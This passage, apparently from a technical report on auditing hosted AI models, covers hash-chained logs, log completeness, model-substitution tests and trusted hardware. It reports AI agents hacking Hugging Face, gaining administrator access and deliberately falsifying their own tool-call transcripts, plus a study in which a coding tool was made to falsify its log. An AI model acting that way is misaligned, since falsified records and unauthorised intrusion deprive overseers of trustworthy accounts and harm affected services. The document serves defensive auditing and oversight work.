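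Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, considers models whose weights keep changing while customers use them. The weights of such a model get a new digest after every update, so a mismatch with the approved digest is inevitable and says nothing about the size of the change. Nagaraj therefore proposes an audit packet with three parts:

(δₜ, hₜ, τₜ)

The change in behaviour is δₜ, the hash of the model's state is hₜ, and the time is τₜ. To measure δₜ, the company and an independent validator agree on a fixed set of questions xᵢ when they first approve the model. After each update, the software compares the probabilities of the possible answers y with those before the update:

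δₜ = Σᵢ Σ_y pₜ₋₁(y|xᵢ) ln[pₜ₋₁(y|xᵢ) / pₜ(y|xᵢ)]

δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the only question is "Can Robin promise a refund?" and the probability of "no" falls from 0.9 to 0.8, δ is about 0.037. Nagaraj prefers this to measuring how far the weights have moved, because a large change in the weights can leave the answers almost the same and a small one can change them considerably.

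The state hashes form a chain:

hₜ = H(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ H(Bₜ))

Wₜ is the new weights and Bₜ is the batch of data that produced the update. The validator holds the latest hash, so the company can't later replace an earlier model or its training data in the record without causing a mismatch. But the validator needs the weights and data behind every link to recompute the chain, and for a large model that is an enormous amount to store.

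Logging every update would be impractical, so the software adds up the values of δ and writes a packet only when the total since the last packet exceeds a threshold ε. If ε is 0.05, the fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would not trigger a packet, but a further fall to 0.7 would bring the total to 0.062 and trigger one. Packets stop both when the model has stopped learning and when the logger is broken, so it would be sensible to add a daily record confirming that the logger is working.

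The running total measures how much the model has changed across updates, not how far it is from the approved model. If the probability of "no" went back from 0.7 to 0.9, the total over all three updates would rise to about 0.22, although the model would answer as it did at the start. The validator should therefore also compare the current answers directly with the original ones. Nagaraj proves that telemetry alone cannot detect arbitrarily small changes and therefore recommends also inspecting the model directly at regular intervals.

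### Events that never reach the log

None of these chains helps if the software never writes the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that also anchors its logs outside the company, lists completeness as a non-goal. It protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives all of them.

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, and it lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway delivered four such emails. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether the agent sent the fourth email.

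Zhao gives a short proof that a stronger seal on an agent's log would not reveal actions the agent left out. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one case, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it sends the same two and a third without approval, which it leaves out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their signatures. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so the log alone cannot establish that the claim is true.

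A single email in the gateway's log disproves the claim if a complete list of approvals contains none that covers it. Confirming the claim requires evidence about every email, and that evidence must come from someone other than the agent or the team that runs it. Zhao's proof assumes that this outside record is accurate.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and then made aider falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger that recorded the traffic between aider and the model from outside the tool exposed every falsification.

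Omissions also occurred without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, it dropped replies from the logs of 19 out of 28 runs with one model, though each log looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 programs for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program.

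Reading a log carefully detected alterations less reliably than comparing it with a second record. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. In a later test, with comparison rules fixed in advance, the outside ledger detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The ledger did not cover some content, such as the text of a tool's final result, which never goes back to the model. Whoever runs the ledger could also falsify it, so the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls and found that they matched the ledger exactly.

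The shop can apply the same idea to its host. Every request that leaves the shop already passes through its gateway, so the gateway can number the requests consecutively, and the shop can require the host to copy those numbers into its log. The 1,000 missing conversations would then appear as gaps. If the host did the numbering, it could number only the 9,000 conversations it chose to record, and the log would have no gaps.

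The shop can also check the log against its bills. If the host charges for 10,000 conversations and its log has 9,000, it has to explain the difference or drop the charge for the other 1,000. Retries and failed requests may account for small discrepancies, so the shop should compare token totals as well. But a correct bill doesn't show which model answered, particularly if the host charges the approved model's price for a substitute.

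Customers who deal with the host directly may have no gateway in between, but they can keep receipts. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes a receipt for each reply that lists the time, a request number, the model the customer asked for and the model that answered. A receipt may omit sensitive details if it notes the omission and the reason. Customers could then check that their conversations appear in the host's log. According to the paper, most users will probably ignore such details, but a few who check would be enough to detect missing conversations. If the host left out a random 10% of conversations and 30 customers each checked one, there would be only about a 4% chance that all 30 were in the log. The host should sign each receipt so that it can't later deny having issued it.

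Receipts can also show whether an agent did what it told the customer it had done. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the tools signs one receipt per call and keeps a list for the session. If Robin says it has issued a refund but no receipt matches, the software can flag the reply. This exposes false statements by the model, but not by whoever controls the program that signs the receipts.

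A log can be false even when its numbering, the bills and the receipts all agree. If the host runs a different model but records all 10,000 conversations, bills for them and puts the approved model's name on every receipt, the shop will find no discrepancy. The shop also needs evidence of which model produced the replies, such as tests of the replies or statements from protected hardware.

### The records behind the Hugging Face reports

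The July attack on Hugging Face put outsiders in much the same position as Robin's shop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis. That analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes in unusual detail where its evidence came from.

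Almost all of it came from OpenAI. Three investigators spent six days at the company over three visits. They couldn't search its systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked. They spoke with nine of its researchers. They couldn't run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

The main records were about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' improvised message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

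METR then tested completeness by comparing the two kinds of record. It picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had been resetting.

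This was a good test, but a sample of 100 can't rule out small omissions. Even if METR had traced every message, about 3% of the activity could still have been missing, at 95% confidence. The test also can't reveal agents that never used the main board, because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for that board. Some agents did communicate elsewhere, though METR believes this was a small share.

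At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, also contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain over the transcript would have passed verification, because the false entry was there from the start. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

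METR thought it unlikely that the message board had been significantly altered, but could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and said that agents had gained administrator access to the servers running it by 19 July. METR saw no successful edits or deletions in its transcripts, but these did not cover the last days before the copy. If an outsider had held a hash of the board from 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, METR could have used it to check for later alterations.

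The investigators also depended on OpenAI to analyse the records. The transcripts were far too long to read in the time available, so METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR spent roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits on the analysis and accepted no other payment. It caught these agents making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and it acknowledges that it might not have noticed if they had lied.

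OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published analysis, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes it. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to have complete transcripts, be able to run every model involved and be allowed to search the training data.

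OpenAI said that the last meaningful attack took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's separate report that it cut off the agents' access that day supports this date.

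## What a customer can verify when another company runs the model

A customer who suspects that a host has swapped a model usually has only the replies, the bill and whatever the host chooses to report, whereas METR could question OpenAI's staff and ask for more transcripts. How much the customer can learn from these depends largely on whether it can get the same model elsewhere.

### Three ways to rent a model

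The shop could build Robin on the developer's own API. It could also use a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps secret, through a cloud company. Microsoft's Azure sells OpenAI's models this way, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that companies offer closed models through other providers for compliance or legal reasons. Or the shop could pay an independent host to run a model with published weights, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The table shows the usual access in each case, though a contract can give any party more or less.

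| | Developer's API | Closed model at a cloud company | Published weights at an independent host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | Developer | Developer; the cloud company's machines hold a copy | Anyone |
| Who can read the full text that reaches the model | Developer | Cloud company, and the developer if their agreement allows it | Host |
| Who can read the serving logs | Developer | Cloud company, and the developer if their agreement allows it | Host |
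| What the shop can compare new replies with | Its own stored replies | Its stored replies, and replies from the developer's API | Its stored replies, and replies from a copy that it runs itself |

In all three cases, the shop can hash the system prompt it wrote, its tool definitions, each request it sends and each reply it receives. If it gives these digests to an outsider at the time, it can show later that it hasn't altered its copy of a conversation. That could settle an argument about whether Robin's prompt said "Never promise a refund" on a particular day. But the digests don't cover anything the host adds, such as the safety prompt that xAI places before a customer's own instructions, so what the model received may differ from what the shop sent.

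If the weights are published, the shop can download the files and compute WEIGHTS-1 itself, so it would recognise a wrong digest if the host reported one. It can't do this for a closed model because the files are secret. The digest should stay the same until the developer announces a change, but the shop has to trust the developer about which file it refers to.

### What a host's own hash is worth

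Suppose the host agrees to return WEIGHTS-1 with every reply. One piece of software generates the reply and another fills in the digest, and nothing ensures that the digest describes the model that produced the reply. If the host moves Robin's traffic to a cheaper model and leaves the reporting code alone, the observed manifest will still match the declared one. A signature wouldn't help, because the host itself would be signing the false digest.

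If the weights are public, the shop could send the host a new random value r, ask for the hash H(r ‖ weights), and check the answer by computing the same hash from its own copy. The host can't compute this hash from a stored digest, so a correct answer shows that it has access to the approved weights. The answer doesn't show that the host used them for Robin's last reply, because they may be on a different server from the one that produced the reply.

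This objection is decisive if the host is willing to lie, because a matching hash from such a host is no evidence that it runs the approved model. The hash still has two uses.

One use of a manifest digest is to commit the host to a precise claim. If a price list only names a model, a host accused of substitution can argue that a compressed copy is still the same model. A digest leaves much less room for argument, because the host has stated that it answered a particular request at 14:02 on 5 October with exactly the files the digest identifies. If a former employee or a search of the servers later shows that it used different files, the statement was false. What the customer could then claim depends on its contract. The host might still plead a mistake if its software merely copied the digest from a settings file, so the customer should ask it to explain in writing how and when it computes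 the digest.

Customers can also use these checks to catch honest errors, which are common. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, running the exam 32 times at each of several hosts. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, had the lowest score. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, and a Microsoft employee explained that it had been running an old version of vLLM, a popular serving engine, which ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and used "medium" for every request. Microsoft updated the software, and within days Azure's score was 93.3%.

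A digest of the weights would have matched throughout. A digest of the serving software could have shown Microsoft, or an attentive customer, that Azure was not running the revision of vLLM that OpenAI had checked. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* links to that revision. In the end, an outside test prompted the fix. The software mismatch would not by itself have shown that reasoning effort was the problem, but it would have given Microsoft a reason to investigate.

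A host has little motive to report a mismatch that doesn't exist, so a customer can treat a reported mismatch as good evidence of a change. The customer still needs other evidence to support a reported match.

### OpenAI's system fingerprint

For some years, OpenAI's API replies included a field called system_fingerprint, which held a short string similar to a configuration hash. OpenAI said the string identified the backend configuration behind the reply, and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system had changed. However, it has not publicly documented exactly what the string depends on.

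Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They took about two measurements a day for each of six model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 requests with the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed. All the requests came from one American account at a stable internet address, so any variation in the strings had to come from OpenAI's side.

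| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the steadiest dated name had 37 values, although developers and researchers generally take a dated name to mean a fixed version. If each name had led to a single configuration, it would have had only one value. For gpt-4.1, two requests picked at random from the two months would have had different values at least 92% of the time, so an alarm set to go off at every change would have sounded almost constantly.

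These figures do not show that OpenAI changed the weights, or that the replies got better or worse. The string may depend on the type of chip, the software build or the group of servers, and a large service can run many combinations at once. Ristea and Mavroudis did not report whether replies with different strings also differed in content, so it is unclear how many of the 223 values reflected a change that users would have noticed. The study does support their main conclusion that a researcher can't use the string to return to a previously tested configuration.

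The strings did give some indication of the model version, though. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or 94% of the values seen under the dated name. This fits OpenAI's documentation, according to which gpt-4o pointed to that version at the time. The two names in the gpt-4.1 family overlapped in the same way, and the other two dated versions of gpt-4o shared no values with any other name. A customer who had collected strings under all the dated names could probably have noticed when OpenAI pointed "gpt-4o" at a different version.

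OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API. Customers can't rely on the field for lasting checks because the provider can withdraw it.

### Testing the replies instead

A customer can also try to recognise the model from what it writes. Suppose the host answers a random 10% of Robin's requests with a cheaper model. The chance that a batch of 20 requests includes at least one substituted reply is

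1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

This test works only if the shop can recognise a substituted reply when the batch includes one. If the cheaper model correctly explains the returns policy for kettles, the shop will see nothing wrong. If only one substituted reply in ten is recognisable, the chance that the batch includes a recognisable one falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and the shop would need about 210 requests to get back to 88%. It would need still more if the approved model sometimes wrote such replies too, a possibility that Su and colleagues allow for in the sample sizes they derived for DIB-Bench.

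Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put the problem in the form of a statistical test. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives reply y to question x, and let P_actual(y|x) be the probability that the API gives it. The host is honest if

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)

for all the questions that customers ask, and any difference counts as substitution. The substitute might be a smaller model, a compressed or retrained copy of the advertised one, or a model from another company. If the host uses a substitute with probabilities P_alt for a fraction ρ of requests, then

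P_actual = (1 − ρ)P_spec + ρP_alt

and the distance between the honest and the actual distribution shrinks in proportion to ρ. A host that substitutes rarely saves less money but is also harder to catch.

Cai and colleagues then tried the available methods, mostly against copies compressed to eight bits per weight. Asking the model what it was revealed its family and developer, but direct questions about its size or compression succeeded less than 5% of the time. Robin's persona configuration would interfere here too, since it has the model identify itself as Robin. In earlier work, classifiers trained on text samples had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%. They did no better than chance at distinguishing originals from compressed copies.

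Benchmarks were little better at telling a compressed model from the original. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. The compressed copy scored higher on a set of difficult science questions. Customers also couldn't rely on comparing outputs word for word. When Cai and colleagues set several commercial APIs to always pick the most likely token, the outputs never exactly matched those from the same models running on the researchers' own machines.

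Model equality testing compares whole batches of replies. For each pair of replies, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. If k(x, x′) is that count, P the approved model and Q the API, the distance between them is

MMD² = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

Suppose two replies from the approved model share 20 tokens on average, two replies from the API also share 20, and a reply from the approved model and a reply from the API share 17. Then MMD² is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17, or 6. To see whether that could be chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches give an MMD² of at least 6.

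This method uses more evidence than a classifier that judges one text at a time, but it weakens quickly when the host mixes replies from the compressed copy with replies from the full model. In simulations with large Llama models, when only 20% of the replies came from the compressed copy, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest host by chance. For smaller models, it seldom detected the compressed copy even when every reply came from it.

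Some APIs also return the probability of each token, which is much more sensitive to the weights than the text is. A customer needs a copy of the approved model to compare these probabilities against. In March 2025, seven of the eleven providers in Cai and colleagues' survey returned at least one probability per token, but Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Cai and colleagues consider this comparison the strongest of the software methods, although their evidence is mainly plots of sample replies, not a measured detection rate. They also found that the probabilities varied with the engine and the chip even when the model was the same.

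Defining an honest host is hard. If any difference from P_spec counts as substitution, almost every honest host would be classed as substituting the model. Pape and colleagues showed that a different serving engine is enough to change the replies, and a sufficiently sensitive test would flag that change. Cai and colleagues point out that Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who developed model equality testing, found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable host. A usable test therefore has to specify which differences the customer will accept.

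### A test that allows for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reference with a set of acceptable configurations. These include different temperatures and sampling limits, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and some compressed weights. A host passes if its replies are no more unusual than the approved model's could be under one of these configurations.

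The auditor runs the approved model on its own machine and uses it to score each reply from the host. The surprisal sₜ at position t is minus the logarithm of the probability that the approved model gives to the token the host actually returned, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. Hₜ is the average surprisal that the model's own choices would have at that position, and σₜ² is the variance. The score of the whole reply is

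z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

If a model chose between the same two tokens at each position of a 30-token reply, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it would pick the unlikely token about three times. A reply that contained that token eight times would have a z-score of just over 3.

An honest host that uses a higher temperature will produce replies that are more surprising overall. The auditor therefore recomputes the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which they sum to about zero. This removes most of the batch-wide shift. Replies from another model tend to remain surprising at any temperature, so the auditor counts the replies with a z above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor runs the same procedure on the approved model under every acceptable configuration, finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay within for each one, and uses the highest.

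Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 honest endpoints (an endpoint is one host's service for one model). Seventeen offered Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and nine offered Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from these endpoints and six substitute models, using short replies of up to 30 tokens and ordinary ones of up to 400. They then simulated audits of 100, 200 and 400 requests. With 200 requests, nearly all the false-alarm rates were below 1%, and the highest at any endpoint was 6.9%. An audit of that size cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

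The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests flagged a host that replaced 10% of its replies.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
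| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The 33% entry means that the audit missed the substitution in about two-thirds of the 200-request batches, even though a batch contained about 20 substituted replies on average. The audit flagged the host if at least eight replies had a z above 3, so most of the substituted replies must have looked normal. With 400 requests, the detection rate rose to 62%.

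Both weak rows concern Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. It has the same number of parameters and presumably costs about the same to run, so a host would save little by using it. The 0% detection rate is still troubling, because the same model was detected 69% of the time when it came from another host. The developer's default settings probably made the difference. Sending more requests didn't help, and even when a quarter of the replies came from this source, audits flagged at most 7% of the batches.

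A compressed copy of the advertised model is a more tempting substitute, and the audit is poor at detecting it. Three endpoints offered Qwen3.8-27B with about four bits per weight, and audits flagged them at most 0.3% of the time. This is partly by design, since whoever draws up the list of acceptable configurations decides what counts as substitution, and this list includes compressed weights. If the shop's contract promises uncompressed weights, a pass doesn't show that the host kept the promise.

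A flag does not prove fraud either. One host of the Qwen model openly adds its own system prompt, and audits flagged it 79% of the time on short replies and 99% on long ones. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and similar penalties out of the acceptable configurations, short-reply audits flagged the developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. Repeated audits also raise the chance of a false alarm. At the worst false-alarm rate of 6.9%, a shop that audited an honest host every month would have a 58% chance of flagging it at least once in a year. A sensible response to a flag is to run a second audit and ask the host what it has changed.

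The researchers measured detection rates on mixtures they made themselves, combining substituted replies from real APIs with replies from the approved model, which they ran on their own machine with default settings. A real host that combined substitution with unusual settings might be easier or harder to catch. The researchers also classed the endpoints as honest based on the hosts' documentation and a short check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 endpoints had been using a substitute that the audit can't detect, they would have counted it as an honest host with a low false-alarm rate.

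For comparison, Mei and colleagues gave two earlier methods, one of them model equality testing, the same list of acceptable configurations. Neither method detected any of the main 10% substitutions in short replies. Mei and colleagues adapted both methods themselves, so the original developers might have detected more, but the result fits what Cai and colleagues found about mixtures.

Any test can fail if the host recognises the questions and treats them differently, so Ristea and Mavroudis recommend using both a public set that others can repeat and a private, changing set that resembles ordinary traffic. API-TAIL suits this approach because it needs only one reply to each question and works on ordinary conversations. The shop might even score Robin's past replies to customers instead of sending test questions. It would first have to calibrate the threshold for Robin's prompt, which wasn't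 tried in the paper.

A customer of a closed model can't do any of this, because scoring a reply requires the weights. If the shop uses the developer's API, it can run an equality test to compare this month's replies with last month's. A difference would suggest that something has changed, but if there is none, the provider might have been using the substitute in both months. If the shop uses a cloud company, it can also compare that company's replies with the developer's. A difference wouldn't show which company had departed from the tested version, and the cause might be an extra filter or a few lines of added instructions.

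### Tests that developers publish

Developers who publish their weights also have a reason to check the hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, received complaints that Kimi scored worse on benchmarks than it should. According to the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused many of these cases. After correcting for those settings, the company still found widespread differences between its own API and those of other hosts.

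Its first public test, which it describes in *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends 4,000 requests to each host and looks at tool calls. One measure is whether the host's model calls a tool when the model on Moonshot's API does. Precision P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made, recall R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made, and the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

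The second measure is the share of tool calls that are in the required format. A host can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In November 2025, Together, a large host, passed the first measure for one version of Kimi K2, but only 72% of its tool calls were valid. Groq's calls were all valid, but it scored 69.5% on the first measure, below the pass mark of 80%. If Together ran the model, more than a quarter of Robin's order lookups might fail. If Groq ran it, Robin would format its lookups correctly but not always make them when it should.

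The pass mark is 80% because Moonshot's API doesn't behave identically from run to run. Its repeated runs scored 84% on average and 82.7% at worst, so a customer who demanded identical behaviour would reject the developer's own service.

*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account published by vLLM, shows how an honest host can fail badly. The engineer loaded Kimi's published files into vLLM and ran Moonshot's test. His installation produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. He found three faults. vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's reply, so the model often continued the customer's text. When an earlier message was empty, the chat template inserted a scrap of program code in its place. vLLM also discarded usable tool calls because their identifiers were in a slightly different format. After Moonshot corrected the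 template, valid calls rose to 1,007, and the score for timing was 83.6%, about the same as Moonshot's API gets when compared with itself.

Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component that blocks the corresponding tokens while the model generates its output. The API also standardizes the tool identifiers in the conversation before passing the conversation to the model. Neither step is part of the published weights.

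Hashes of the published files would not have revealed the faults in the failed trial. The trial used Moonshot's own weights and chat template, so their digests would have matched exactly. The faults lay in how the template and the engine worked together, and the service used as the standard contained parts that Moonshot hadn't published with the weights. If the shop wants the advertised performance, it needs a manifest of the system the developer tested, which may be the developer's own API.

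Moonshot has since extended its test to six checks, which cover whether the host enforces the right settings, reads images correctly, handles very long answers, calls tools properly and completes coding tasks. The long-answer check uses mathematics competition problems and exposes faults that short benchmarks miss, such as errors from compression. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a small company is more likely to consult the public ranking of hosts that Moonshot has promised than to run all the checks itself.

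OpenAI has a lighter test for hosts of its gpt-oss models. The test sends a series of requests that call for tools. A host passes if none of the requests is invalid and the host scores over 90% both on succeeding in at least one of several attempts and on succeeding in all of them. OpenAI describes this as a smoke test that doesn't guarantee accuracy, and also advises hosts to run full benchmarks. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, publishes a similar tool for its M2 model.

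These tests measure whether a host's service works like the developer's, so a different model that is good at calling tools might do well on some of them. The results also describe the host on only one day, and the company that sets the pass mark may sell a competing API. Even so, a shop choosing a host may find these tests more useful than a test of which model is running, because a host can run the right model and still fail a quarter of the order lookups.

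### A mark in the reasoning summary

If the host cooperates once, at the start, an auditor can put a secret mark in later replies. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the mark in the short summary of the model's reasoning that some services show beside an answer. The auditor uses a secret key to choose a list of tokens for each approved model, with little overlap between the lists. It then trains a small set of extra weights that makes the model use tokens from its own list more often in summaries. The host switches these weights on only for the summary, so the answer should stay the same.

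To check a reply, the auditor needs only the summary, the key and the name of the model that the host claims to have used. It counts the tokens on that model's list, C, and computes

Z = (C − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the count in known summaries of the same length. If known summaries average 45 listed tokens with a standard deviation of 5, and Robin's has 26, Z is −3.8 and the claim is doubtful. The auditor can also compute the score for every other approved model and see which fits best.

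Zhang and colleagues report that the method reliably detects when the host uses a model of a different family or size, with few false alarms. It treats a compressed copy as the same model, although they study compression separately. The method depends on the auditor keeping the key secret, and detection is less reliable if the host has another model rewrite the summary.

The most important limit is that the mark is in the summary, not in the answer the customer relies on. If separate software writes the two, the host can use the approved model to produce a genuine summary and a cheaper model to produce the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that evidence about the answer would require a firm link between the two texts or attestation from the machines that serve the model.

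## Attestation and proofs of computation

A host can report any digest, because its own software fills in the value. The digest is stronger evidence if the processor computes it and the host can't edit the result. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor isolated from the machine's operator, can do this. It produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. Another approach is to check the model's arithmetic, either by sampling parts of the computation or by requiring a mathematical proof of all of it.

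### From start-up to an accepted reply

Suppose Robin's host runs the model in a TEE. The shop can then tie each reply to a measurement in five steps.

1. At start-up, the processor hashes the software it is about to run in the protected part, including the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its settings. The result is the measurement m.
2. The protected software creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected part, and the software hands the public key, pk, to the processor.
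3. The shop sends a fresh random value n, and the processor signs a report: σ = Sign_chip(m ‖ H(pk) ‖ n). The signing key belongs to the chip, and the chip's maker has issued a certificate for it.
4. The shop checks the certificate, the signature and n, which together show that a genuine chip made the report recently. It then compares m with the measurement of a published build of the software.
5. The shop encrypts Robin's requests so that only the holder of the private key can read them, and accepts only replies signed with that key.

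Without the comparison, the shop would learn only that a genuine chip was running some software. The key prevents the host from getting a genuine report from one protected machine while answering Robin's customers from an ordinary server.

The comparison depends on a reproducible build. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same bytes, anyone can compute m and read what the code does. If the source is secret, the shop can tell whether m has changed since last month, but not whether the software signs only replies that the approved model generated. The graphics processor also needs protection, since it does most of a language model's arithmetic. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips have a protected mode and sign their own reports, which software on the main processor can check before sending any data to the graphics processor.

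Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a regulator or researcher can check a signed reply in this way without access to the weights, and that any change to the attested configuration produces a different report. They assume that the provider sets up the TEE correctly, and they warn that the scheme does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Ristea and Mavroudis are too pessimistic when they write that the necessary key management does not yet exist for AI systems, since at least two companies already run services of this kind.

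### Weights that load after start-up

The start-up measurement m covers the program that loads the model's weights but not the weights themselves, because the server reads them from disk after it boots. A host could therefore keep the attested software and put a compressed model on the disk without changing m.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that rents out models running in TEEs, describes how its open-source tool Modelwrap closes the gap. It downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files and packs them in a fixed order into a read-only disk image. It then divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and computes the root of a Merkle tree over them. Tinfoil puts this root in the kernel's start-up settings, which the processor measures. As a result, m depends on the root, and therefore on every byte of the weights, before the server has read any of them.

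A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity enforces the match. Whenever the serving engine reads a block, dm-verity hashes it, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the measured value. If they differ, the engine gets a read error instead of the data. The engine needs no changes. Checking every read is stronger than checking a signature before loading, because a malicious operator could alter the disk between the signature check and the read.

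In Robin's manifest, the start-up measurement would replace SOFTWARE-1, and the disk root would cover the weights, tokenizer and chat template, which are normally stored in the same folder. The system prompt arrives with each request, so the shop would still hash it separately.

The check adds little overhead once the model is running. Every 4-kilobyte block needs a 32-byte hash, which adds about 0.8% to the storage. In Tinfoil's tests, the one-time preparation of the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so the shop relies on the measured software and the memory protection to keep them intact. The figures and the description are Tinfoil's own, and the figures don't include the overhead of running in a TEE.

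Anyone can run Modelwrap on a model with public weights and check whether the root matches, but only an auditor with access to the weights can do this for a closed model.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. When Apple announced the design in 2024, its security engineers promised to record the measurements of all the code on the servers in a public, append-only log, and to publish the software images so that outside researchers could inspect them. The customer's device compares the hashes itself, and encrypts each request to the keys of particular servers only if their attested measurements appear in the log.

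Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the servers, so this is close to the case that worries Ristea and Mavroudis. The public log makes it risky for Apple to run special software for one target, since researchers could find the extra entry. Apple also says an outside observer monitors its checks of the hardware. But someone who doesn't trust Apple's chips can't rely on another manufacturer's instead.

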